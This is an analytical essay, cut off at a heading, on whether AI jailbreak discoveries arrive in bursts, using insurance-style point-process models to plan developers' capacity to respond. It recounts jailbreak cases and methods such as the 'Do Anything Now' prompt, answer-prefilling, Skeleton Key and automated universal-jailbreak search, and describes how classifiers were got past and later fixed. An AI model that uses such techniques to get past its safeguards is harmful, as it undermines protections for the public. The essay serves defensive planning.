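# Do jailbreaks arrive in bursts? Correlated discovery and the capacity of AI labs to respond

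## Jailbreaks, fixes and the work between them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to refuse requests they consider dangerous, such as a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak adds to or rewrites such a request so that the model answers anyway. Users were sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and no developer has eliminated them since. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had examined. It also records progress, with the later of two models released six months apart taking forty times as much expert effort to jailbreak.

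Developers therefore depend on fixing jailbreaks as well as preventing them. They try to learn of each new one early and fix it before anyone uses it to do serious harm. The staff and time this takes depend on how many jailbreaks there are and when they arrive. A team that easily handles one a month may fail badly if six of the year's twelve arrive in the same week.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and families

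A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour or a handful of requests, while a universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without having to be redesigned for each. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days as an example of a universal jailbreak. Users could attach the same text to questions about hacking, weapons or sex, and the model would answer.

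Researchers define a universal jailbreak differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, counts a jailbreak as universal if it consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires a nearly automatic way of converting any question into one that the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards. A method that draws vague answers to most chemistry questions meets the first definition but not the second.

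In practice, too, universality is a matter of degree, and a determined attacker can sometimes succeed without a universal jailbreak. Early in 2025 Anthropic invited the public to extract answers to eight prohibited questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. There were 339 participants, and four teams succeeded. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, published by HackerOne, which hosts such programmes, reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" one, and two strung together several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that even those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of work to get the eighth.

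A different grouping, the jailbreak family, matters more to the developer who has to fix the problem. A family is a set of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, so one fix might block them all. Published taxonomies do not settle how many families there are. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sort single-prompt jailbreaks by mechanism into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms; *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the attempts from a testing challenge into seven families. Neither scheme was built to predict which jailbreaks a single fix will stop. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a fix based on one jailbreak also stops similar ones. They took one example from each of six attack strategies, had a language model generate many similar attacks, and trained a filter on the results. Attacks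 of the kinds the filter had seen succeeded 99.6% less often, and new variants of them 93.6% less often. So a fix based on a single report can block most of a family, at least in the laboratory, though some variants still get through.

### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, is the innermost layer. Developers also run classifiers around the model. These are usually smaller AI systems that read the user's input, the model's output or both, and block exchanges that look harmful. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a check that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, or 500 per million instead of 3,800. Most of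 the flagged exchanges presumably come from people with harmless aims, which is why developers care so much about false positives.

Other layers act on the user rather than on a single request. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviewer decides whether to report the worst cases to the authorities. OpenAI treats accounts it assesses as higher risk more conservatively. The last layer is monitoring after the fact. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations, which can be slow because nobody is waiting for an answer. This can reveal a jailbreak that no outsider has reported.

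Together the layers make jailbreaks hard to find. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the newest Anthropic system in the 2026 paper that got all eight target answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But experts working outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for a close predecessor, using automated tools and much effort. Better safeguards reduce the number of reports a developer has to handle, but have not eliminated them.

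### One report, from arrival to fix

A jailbreak report goes through roughly seven steps. Some need mainly human attention and others mainly computing power, and a report can get stuck at any of them.

| Step | What it mainly needs | Where a report can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | People to read and route reports | In an unwatched mailbox, or with a finder who has no channel |
| Reproduction | An expert, and some computing power to run the model | For missing prompts or details |
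| Severity rating | Experts in the field at risk | In a dispute over how much harm is possible |
| Building a fix | Computing power, and people to choose the examples | For a remedy, if the weakness is new |
| Testing for false positives | Computing power, and people to judge the cost to ordinary users | For that judgement |
| Deployment | Engineers | For a release slot |
| Rechecking | Testers, ideally from outside | For the testers; a failure sends the report back to the building step |

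The best-documented recent case, an unusual one, began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills and strong safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

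Intake went badly. Anthropic complained at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and had to work from a report it believed to be the source. Less prominent finders can fare worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that most developers offer no official route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

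Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak, because some claims turn out to be false or inaccurately described. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a different jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of the model's launch, and that Anthropic denied it was one. Staff also have to spot duplicates. Anthropic's separate bounty for ordinary software flaws, for example, pays only for the first of several identical reports and makes a single payment for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It also requires each report to include reproducible steps.

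For the Amazon report, reproduction and rating ran together. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It concluded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, and CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June. (Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a common severity scale.)

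Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extremely strong. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Patch latency is the time from when a developer learns of a jailbreak to when it deploys a working fix. Here it was about 19 days counting from the export controls, and perhaps slightly more, since Anthropic seems to have heard of the problem before the government acted. Latencies are hard to compare because a developer that counts from the day it reproduced a jailbreak will report a shorter latency for the same work than one that counts from the first email. Latency also differs from exposure. Fable 5 was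 offline for most of those 19 days, so the public could not use the jailbreak on it then.

Very little of such a delay has to be machine time. In a 2025 test on stored attack data, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. The new classifier cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Deploying a classifier could then take days. The test started with attacks already collected and sorted, so it left out intake, reproduction and any argument about severity. For live cases, Anthropic gave a range of one to ten days when adjusting the classifiers is enough, and weeks to months when a jailbreak exposes a more fundamental problem.

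Response capacity is the number of reports a developer can investigate and fix per unit of time, given its staff, tools and computing power. The slowest step limits it. More processors will train a classifier faster, but they won't speed up a report waiting for the only biologist who can judge whether the model's answer is dangerous. Developers can also increase capacity by reassigning staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. This works best when the developer knows in advance that it will need them.

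Utilisation is the share of response capacity that incoming work takes up on average. Suppose a team needs two weeks for a report like Amazon's and handles one at a time. Its capacity is about two reports a month, so if one arrives each month on average, its utilisation is 50% and it is idle half the time on average. If three reports arrive on the same day, the team fixes the first after two weeks, the second after four and the third after six. The last report's patch latency is three times what it would be if it had arrived alone, even though the work per report and the yearly average are unchanged.

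### What chance alone produces

How often should a developer expect three reports in a month? The standard starting point is the Poisson process, a model of events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. Imagine a large number of people who search for jailbreaks without any contact, each with a tiny chance of success on any given day. A discovery yesterday makes a discovery today neither more nor less likely. If the average is λ discoveries a month, the probability of exactly k in a given month is

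P(k) = λᵏ e⁻λ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

If jailbreak discoveries are independent and average one a month, a rate chosen only for illustration, a given month has a 37% chance of no discoveries, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two, and 8% of three or more. The chance that all twelve months of a year stay below three is 0.92^12, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one month has three or more. About one year in five has a month with four or more. A typical year also has four or five months with no discoveries.

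Even if jailbreaks are discovered independently, most years will therefore include something like a quiet spring followed by three jailbreaks in June, so an apparent burst may be due to chance alone. If anything, the calculation understates how common such bursts are, because it counts only those that fall within a calendar month. Observers notice several jailbreaks in any thirty days, including periods that span two months.

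But there are good reasons to doubt that real discoveries are independent or arrive at a steady rate. The Amazon report and the disputed claim both came within days of Fable 5's launch, which probably contributed to both, since a new model draws many testers at once. People who look for jailbreaks also read one another's work. If discoveries cluster more than the Poisson process predicts, how does that affect the number of staff a developer needs, its patch latency, and the claims it can honestly make about safety?

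## Common causes, contagion and batches: actuarial models of clustered events

In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean. If jailbreak discoveries are independent and average one a month, the variance of the monthly counts should also be about one. The index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean, is 1 for a Poisson process and higher when events cluster. Koops, Saxena and colleagues (2018), in *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input*, call a variance above the mean "overdispersion" and cite studies that found it in real arrivals.

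The index measures how strongly events cluster, but a developer also needs to know why they do. Hiring before a model launch helps much more if launches cause the bursts than if newly published techniques do. Insurers have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers, because an insurer that misjudges how many claims can arrive at once may go bankrupt. Much of their recent work concerns cyber attacks.

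### Real clusters and false ones

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three types of cyber risk. An idiosyncratic risk, such as an internal error, affects one firm independently of the rest. A systematic risk comes from something many firms share, such as server software. A systemic risk spreads from firm to firm, as a computer worm does.

For jailbreaks, systematic risk corresponds to a common cause, which is an outside event that makes many discoveries more likely at once, such as a new search method or a model release. Systemic risk corresponds to contagion, in which one discovery makes others more likely, usually because people read about it and try something similar. Clusters can also come from batches, which are groups of reports that arrive together and each need work. A research group that tests a model for three months and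 emails its eight findings together has produced a batch, even if no outside event or earlier discovery made those findings more likely.

Reports can also cluster when discoveries don't. Suppose people independently discover one jailbreak a month on average, but keep their findings until a bounty programme opens every six months. The programme then receives an average of six reports in each of two months of the year, and none in the other ten. The index of the monthly report counts is 6, although the discoveries follow a Poisson process. For half-yearly counts, the index is 1. An embargo, which is an agreement to delay publication until a fixed date, can have the same effect when it ends. The staff still face a surge of work, but they would be wrong to conclude that people are finding jailbreaks faster.

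Real cases can be hard to classify. Suppose five people report the same technique on the same day. If they all saw it in one social media post, there was one discovery. The five reports are a batch for the staff who read and sort them, but the engineers have only one thing to fix. If all five used a newly released search tool that led them to the technique, they made five discoveries with a common cause. If one person found the technique and the other four adapted it to get past a filter, that is contagion, and the engineers may have five variants to block. The count is five in every case, so the developer has to look at the dates and ask the five people how they came across the technique.

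When one technique works on four companies' models, whether the reports are clustered depends on whose workload is being counted. Each company receives only one report, while a shared body that handled reports for all four would receive a batch of four. An insurer that covered all four would call this systematic risk, since similar training has presumably given the models a shared weakness. If the finder tries the technique on one company's model at a time, moving to the next only after it works, the reports will be spread over weeks and look like contagion between companies.

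A model release that draws thousands of testers is the clearest common cause. If the testers work separately, their discoveries are independent given the higher rate. But testers often post their successes, and others build on them, so a launch probably starts some contagion as well. The two reports that followed Claude Fable 5's launch fit either explanation.

### Batches: the compound Poisson process

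The standard actuarial model of insurance losses has two parts, the number of claims and the size of each. Awiszus and colleagues call it the frequency-severity approach. The same mathematics works for batches of reports if each batch is treated as a claim and the number of reports in it as the claim's size.

Let batches arrive as a Poisson process, λ of them a month on average, and let each contain a random number B of reports. This is a compound Poisson process. The mean number of reports a month is λE[B], where E[B] is the average batch size, and the variance is λE[B²], where E[B²] is the average of the squared sizes. The rate λ cancels, so the index of dispersion is

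E[B²] / E[B]

If every batch contains three reports, the index is 3. Rare large batches can raise the index well above the average batch size. Suppose nine deliveries in ten contain a single report and the tenth contains ten. The average size is 1.9, the average squared size is 10.9, and the index is 5.7. More than half of all reports arrive in a batch of ten, even though only one delivery in ten is that large. The index equals the average size of the batch to which a randomly chosen report belongs, so it is a good measure of the crowding around a typical report in the queue.

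The formula requires batch sizes to be independent of the number of batches. That assumption sometimes fails for cyber insurance. Awiszus and colleagues cite a study in which firms that had more hacking breaches also tended to have worse ones. A model launch might likewise bring both more batches and larger ones, in which case the formula would understate the variance.

### Common causes: the Cox process

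A Cox process is a Poisson process whose rate is itself random. One can think of it as two steps. First, something outside the process sets the rate for the period: a launch, a new tool, or nothing in particular. Then events occur independently at that rate. Let Λ be the number of events one would expect in the counting window if one knew the rate. The variance of the counts is E(Λ), the ordinary Poisson variation, plus Var(Λ), the variation in the rate. Dividing by the mean gives an index of

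1 + Var(Λ) / E(Λ)

Suppose that five months in six are quiet, with a rate of 0.5 discoveries a month, and one in six is busy, with a rate of 3.5. The average rate is (5 × 0.5 + 3.5) / 6 = 1, the same as in the earlier Poisson example. The variance of the rate is 1.25, so the index is 2.25.

| | Poisson, rate always 1 | Cox, rate 0.5 or 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average discoveries a month | 1 | 1 |
| Index of dispersion | 1 | 2.25 |
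| Chance of a month with none | 37% | 51% |
| Chance of a month with five or more | 0.37% | 4.6% |
| Average gap between such months | About 23 years | About 22 months |

A manager who knew only the average rate and assumed independence would expect five discoveries in a month perhaps once in a career. In the Cox model, it happens roughly every two years. The manager would also see more months without discoveries than expected, and might cut staff as a result.

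The index depends on the counting window. In this example, daily counts would have an index of 1.04, because the expected number of discoveries each day would be so small that its variation would hardly matter. A developer that looks only at daily counts could miss clustering that is obvious in monthly ones.

Whether the developer can predict the busy months also matters, though it doesn't change the index. The developer knows Λ in advance and can move staff in time if the busy months are its own launch months, but not if they follow a new search method that an outside laboratory publishes without warning.

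### Contagion: the Hawkes process

In a Cox process one discovery never causes another. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, allows for this. Its rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The function φ describes how much each event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio m, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

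Koops and colleagues also describe the process as a set of family trees. "Immigrants" arrive independently at rate μ, and each immigrant and each descendant has m children on average. If m is below 1, every family eventually dies out, and the average family size, including the immigrant, is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

Over a long period, this is a compound Poisson process in which each batch is a family. With a Poisson number of children for each event, the average squared family size is 1/(1 − m)³. Dividing it by the average size gives an index of

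1 / (1 − m)²

| Branching ratio m | Average family size | Long-run index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

Raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the number of discoveries that each one directly triggers, but it multiplies the index by 25. When m is near 1, a small error in estimating it therefore causes a large error in predicting bursts.

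These are long-run figures. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) shows that shorter counting windows understate them, because part of each family falls outside the window. If a published jailbreak keeps inspiring variants for two months, weekly counts will miss most of the contagion. Longer windows yield fewer counts, and the eight quarters in two years of data are too few to estimate a variance well.

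Activity grows exponentially while the branching ratio is above 1. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, argues that such episodes are normal in many self-exciting systems and that researchers miss them by assuming that the ratio is constant and below 1. Every epidemic wave starts with a ratio above 1 and ends when people change their behaviour or too few people are left to infect. A jailbreak technique could spread similarly for a week or two, until people have tried the obvious variants or the developer has blocked them.

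Epidemic models explicitly account for a shrinking pool of targets. In *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026) divide firms into three groups: susceptible to an attack, infected, and recovered or secured. As the first group shrinks, the contagion slows. They validated the model on attacks attributed to the LockBit ransomware group between May and July 2024, then applied it to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. The model also treats infection from a sister company separately from infection from outside. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent to infection from a sister company would be a technique that moves from one of a developer's models to another.

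### Telling a common cause from contagion

Monthly counts of discoveries often can't show which of these mechanisms is at work, even if we know their exact distribution, because different mechanisms can produce the same one. For example, the negative binomial distribution is a common choice for counts that vary more than a Poisson process allows. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (2022) derives it from batches that arrive as a Poisson process. *Mixed membership analysis of genome-wide expression data* (2007) obtains it from Poisson counts with varying rates and also uses it to model contagion.

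The index also does not determine the chance of a very bad month. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean (1) and index (2.25) as the Cox example gives a 3.7% chance of five or more discoveries, compared with 4.6% in the Cox example. The difference is small here, but it grows for rarer events.

Comparing the index across windows of different lengths helps a little. With true batches, the index is the same for daily and yearly counts. If finders store up reports, it falls back towards 1 once the window is longer than their delay. But with both contagion and busy spells, the index rises as the window lengthens and then levels off, so this test does not separate those two.

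A researcher who assumes contagion will therefore find it. Hardiman and Bouchaud rearrange the formula for the index to estimate the branching ratio as 1 − √(mean/variance). For the Cox example, this gives 1 − √(1/2.25), or 0.33. The researcher would conclude that every three discoveries trigger one more on average, although no discovery in the example triggers another.

More elaborate methods can produce larger errors. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) fitted a Hawkes process to Poisson events whose rate changed from time to time. There was no contagion, so the true branching ratio was 0, but the estimate was close to 1. They were disputing a claim by Hardiman, Bouchaud and a co-author that price changes in S&P 500 share index futures had a branching ratio at the critical value of 1. Filimonov and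 Sornette had estimated 0.7 to 0.8 and attributed the difference to biases of this kind. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) describes the same problem in earthquake research. Since specialists with long, precisely timed records of trades disagreed about the branching ratio, an estimate for jailbreaks deserves a lot of suspicion.

The delays between events are more informative than the counts. Under a common cause, discoveries occur independently at any point in the busy period, while under contagion they follow earlier discoveries after typical delays. Sornette tested whether this difference is enough to separate the two explanations, using 200 simulated records with a burst of contagion and 200 with a fivefold surge of outside events. Choosing between the explanations based on the data, he detected contagion in 71% of the records that had it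 and wrongly reported it in 0.5% of those with only the outside surge.

That is encouraging, but a typical record with contagion had about 750 events, which would take more than sixty years to collect at one discovery a month. Sornette also gave the test the correct value for how long one event influences later ones. In a simpler version that did not include the outside surge as a possible explanation, assuming twice the true duration raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 34%.

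A shorter record may be enough if there is other evidence about who influenced whom. Sornette also studied the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, using only 135 dated cases. He knew that one traveller had started it, and epidemiologists had measured the usual delay between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infected. His method attributed about 27 infections to the traveller, close to the 26 that contact tracers had found. It also dated the end of the rapid spread to 28 May, although new cases kept rising until 1 June because people infected earlier were still falling ill. Jailbreak reports could likewise peak after the contagion is over.

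Jailbreak research produces something like contact-tracing data, because papers cite the attacks they build on and a developer can ask each finder where the idea came from. A few dozen honest answers would probably reveal more about contagion than several years of monthly jailbreak counts.

### Adding the outside shocks to a model of cyber attacks

Another solution is to list the likely common causes and put them in the model. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, did this for cyber attacks, with the publication of software vulnerabilities as the outside shocks. Their formula for the rate of attacks is

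λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ̄(t − T̄ₖ, Ȳₖ) + Σ φ(t − Tₙ, Yₙ)

The first term is the constant background rate. The first sum adds the effect of each vulnerability, published at time T̄ₖ, and the second adds the effect of each earlier attack, at time Tₙ. Ȳₖ and Yₙ allow some vulnerabilities and attacks to matter more than others. All the effects fade exponentially.

They first tried the method on simulated attacks with a true branching ratio of 0.71. They estimated 0.69 when the model included the outside shocks and 1.04 when it left them out. This error changes the forecast, because attacks should keep multiplying when the ratio is above 1, while each wave dies out at 0.71. The test was severe, with about forty outside shocks a day that each raised the rate of attacks much more than an attack did. Weaker shocks would presumably cause a smaller error.

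They then used Hackmageddon, a public list of significant cyber attacks with 2,528 entries for 2021. They fitted the model four times, with a longer list of vulnerabilities each time.

| Vulnerabilities in the model | Number in 2021 | Estimated branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61 |
| Those linked to attacks on the Hackmageddon list | 128 | 0.58 |
| Those that a US agency lists as exploited | 175 | 0.56 |
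| All in the US national database with a severity score above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

The data contain about seven attacks a day. When the statistical model leaves out vulnerabilities, contagion accounts for about 4.2 of the seven. When it includes the longest list of vulnerabilities, contagion accounts for 2.5 and vulnerabilities account for 2.0. The model also fit the data better as the list grew.

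The estimate of 0.36 may still be too high, because it counts any shared cause missing from the list, such as a new hacking tool or a war, as contagion. It could also be too low, because the longest list adds nearly fifty vulnerabilities a day, each with a tiny estimated effect, and the confidence interval for that effect runs from about a sixth of the estimate to almost twice it. I trust the direction of the change more than the final number.

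A developer that wants to estimate contagion between jailbreaks should do the same, and the list is easier to compile. It would include model launches, new search tools, bounty openings, competitions and embargo end dates, most of which are public or in the developer's calendar.

### An insurer that can help five clients a day

Boumezoued and colleagues also considered a responder with limited capacity. In their example, an insurer can help five clients a day during a ten-day wave of attacks, or fifty in all, and every attack leads to a request for help. The insurer begins its response on day three, when requests first exceed what it can handle.

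In this example the insurer can't hire anyone, so it has to slow the attacks. The researchers assume that new vulnerabilities stop adding to the danger once the response begins. The insurer can then also reduce the background rate, for instance by getting clients to change their passwords, weaken the after-effects of earlier attacks by patching and isolating machines, and make later attacks less contagious.

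Reducing the background rate worked best. When the insurer eliminated it, the total stayed within 50. When the insurer halved it, the total exceeded 50 in some of the 10,000 simulations, and it did so more often when the insurer left the rate unchanged. Halving both the background rate and the after-effects of earlier attacks kept the total to 49 or fewer in 99.5% of simulations. Dealing with the after-effects alone made little difference because they fade within days.

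Clustering is only part of this insurer's problem. The fitted model produces about seven attacks a day in the long run and the insurer can handle five, so it would fall behind even if attacks came at regular intervals. The researchers also looked for the mildest response that would keep the expected number of requests within daily capacity, after allowing for the backlog, and found that cutting the background rate by about a third was enough. But requests would still exceed capacity on many days. If they were independent and averaged 4.7 a day, six or more would arrive on about one day in three.

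AI developers can also slow the flow of work. They can restrict a risky feature, tighten the rules for suspicious accounts or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, take a model offline. These measures disrupt service for legitimate users, so a developer would want to know in advance how large a backlog justifies them. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) addresses a related problem, using machine learning to adapt a defence while attacks arrive in self-exciting clusters.

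### Why pooling fails

Insurance works because independent losses average out. Suppose each client's yearly loss has variance σ², and the correlation between any two clients' losses is ρ. With n clients, the variance of the average loss per client is

σ² [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of the average loss approaches zero as clients join. With 100 clients, the standard deviation of the average is 10% of a single client's. If ρ is 0.1, it is 33% with 100 clients and still 32% with a million. At that correlation, adding clients beyond the first few dozen hardly reduces the risk, because the remaining risk is mostly shared by all of them.

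An insurer that covers houses against storms can make its claims less correlated by selling policies in distant regions. Awiszus and colleagues point out that cyber risk is harder to spread geographically, since firms on different continents may run the same software.

The same arithmetic applies to pooled response teams. Several AI developers could share a group of specialists, such as biologists who judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, and together they would need fewer than if each hired its own. This works well if the developers need the specialists at different times. But if one jailbreak technique works on four companies' models, all four will want the biologists in the same week. Pooling within a company has the same weakness, because a safeguards team can borrow engineers from a product team in an ordinary month, but a model launch may keep both teams busy at once.

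### Is it worth planning for clusters?

One study of security spending suggests that clustering might matter less than all this implies. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models an organisation that faces about sixty attacks a year, following a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.6. The organisation can keep investing in security. These investments make each attack less likely to succeed but lose value over time. Callegaro and colleagues calculated the best policy, which raises spending after an attack because further attacks are then more likely, and compared it with simpler policies.

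The adaptive policy beat the best constant rate of spending by up to 15%, measured by the benefit of the investment minus its cost. For an organisation that started with no additional security, its advantage was 7.6% to 11.4% over a plan based on a Poisson process whose average was too low because it counted only the background attacks. Its advantage over a Poisson plan with the correct average was only 0.04% to 0.6%, so getting the average right mattered far more than knowing about the clusters.

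Callegaro and colleagues also report that more clustering justifies more spending. They found that the organisation should invest substantially more when the effect of each attack fades slowly than when it fades quickly. However, slower fading also means more attacks. With their parameters, the long-run average is about 68 a year with slow fading and 33 with fast fading, so much of the extra spending is probably a response to the larger number. The comparison with equal averages is a better test of clustering, and the difference there was slight.

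This is because losses in their model simply add up. Ten attacks in one week cost the same, on average, as ten attacks spread over a year, if the defences are equally strong. Delays in a response team don't simply add up, because reports that arrive together have to queue. An organisation can therefore nearly ignore clustering if it cares only about its average yearly loss, but not if it has promised to fix every jailbreak within two weeks.

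### How far the analogy holds

The actuarial models can also describe the timing of jailbreaks. Common causes, contagion and batches all have plausible counterparts there, and the formulas for the index don't depend on what the events are. But numbers estimated for other events, such as the branching ratios of 0.36 and 0.61 for cyber attacks in 2021, are no guide to the values for jailbreaks.

A worm copies itself from machine to machine, but a jailbreak technique spreads when people read about it and decide to try it. A developer may therefore be able to reduce contagion by asking finders to delay publication until it has a fix. But reports held under an embargo may all become public together.

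The insurer in the example has to help each client separately, whereas one fix may deal with several jailbreaks from the same family, so ten reports in a week could require ten fixes or only two. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also protect all of its users at once, while a software company's customers may take months to install a patch. The developer cannot do this for copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

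Finally, attackers can choose their timing. Awiszus and colleagues include strategic behaviour under systemic risk and model it with game theory, because a random process with a fixed formula does not account for it. Someone who has found three jailbreaks and wants to do harm might save them until just after a major launch, when the developer's staff already have a backlog.

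## What the public record of jailbreaks shows

No complete list of jailbreaks exists, so we can't use the simplest test of whether they arrive in bursts, which would be to count them by date. Some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media, some tell only the developer, and some have signed agreements that forbid them to tell anyone else. The public record consists of cases that developers, government testers and researchers chose to publish, and most of the well-dated ones are from 2026.

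### Before 2026

ChatGPT users were sharing the "Do Anything Now" prompt by early 2023. Later that year, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that automated search on open models could produce jailbreaks that also worked on commercial chatbots. In April 2024 Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits very long prompts, and in June Microsoft described Skeleton Key, which gets a model to loosen its own rules. It can be hard to tell whether a developer has permanently fixed a weakness. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, who follows jailbreaks on his blog, was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever solved the problem described in the 2023 paper.

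In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported more than 3,000 hours of testing on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without a universal jailbreak. Soon afterwards, participants in Anthropic's public challenge found one. In May, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4 reported that attackers sometimes succeeded by controlling the start of the model's answer, which Willison recognised as his favourite technique. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies says the team found several attacks on them and worked with OpenAI on fixes.

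### January to May 2026

In January, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that testers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on its newest safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find one high-risk vulnerability. It also described two kinds of attack that had worked on the older safeguards. Both exploited classifiers that evaluated a user's request separately from the model's answer, and Anthropic switched to a classifier that evaluates the two together.

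On 17 February AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated way of searching for universal jailbreaks. The method succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and the one that screens requests to GPT-5. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the Anthropic system with only one complete success, so it seems to have been the older system, not the one announced in January. AISI told both companies before publishing, and both built specific mitigations. The method was hard to use. AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. AISI had also used accounts that were exempt from bans.

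Two smaller disclosures followed within days. On 18 February, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) published what they describe as the largest study so far of attacks that control the start of a model's answer. They tested models whose weights anyone can download. On 26 February, Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN (2026) published a low-severity jailbreak that worked on eight models from five developers.

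In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it, according to CNAS.

### Did the institute jailbreak Fable 5?

CNAS also writes that Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, published with the model on 9 June, reports a jailbreak by the institute. Willison noted in mid-June that Anthropic was still saying nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true because they refer to different tests.

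Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) quotes the institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, though they were still modifying the attack when the model launched. CNAS reports both times but omits the difficulty with long tasks.

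The statement about universal jailbreaks comes from a bug bounty. Participants in its public part made about 100,000 attempts, totaling roughly 1,000 hours of work, on an older model with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

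The bounty result after 1,000 hours and the institute's result after a few hours could both be correct. Bounty participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. The institute combined automated methods with manual work and cybersecurity experts. Anthropic also uses "universal" here for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and does not say whether the institute's jailbreak qualifies. That jailbreak seems to work on a broad range of single questions but unreliably on the long tasks that Anthropic worries about most.

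Anthropic's claim is true but easy to read too much into. In the same document, the company says it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though for single questions they lasted a few hours.

### June to the autumn

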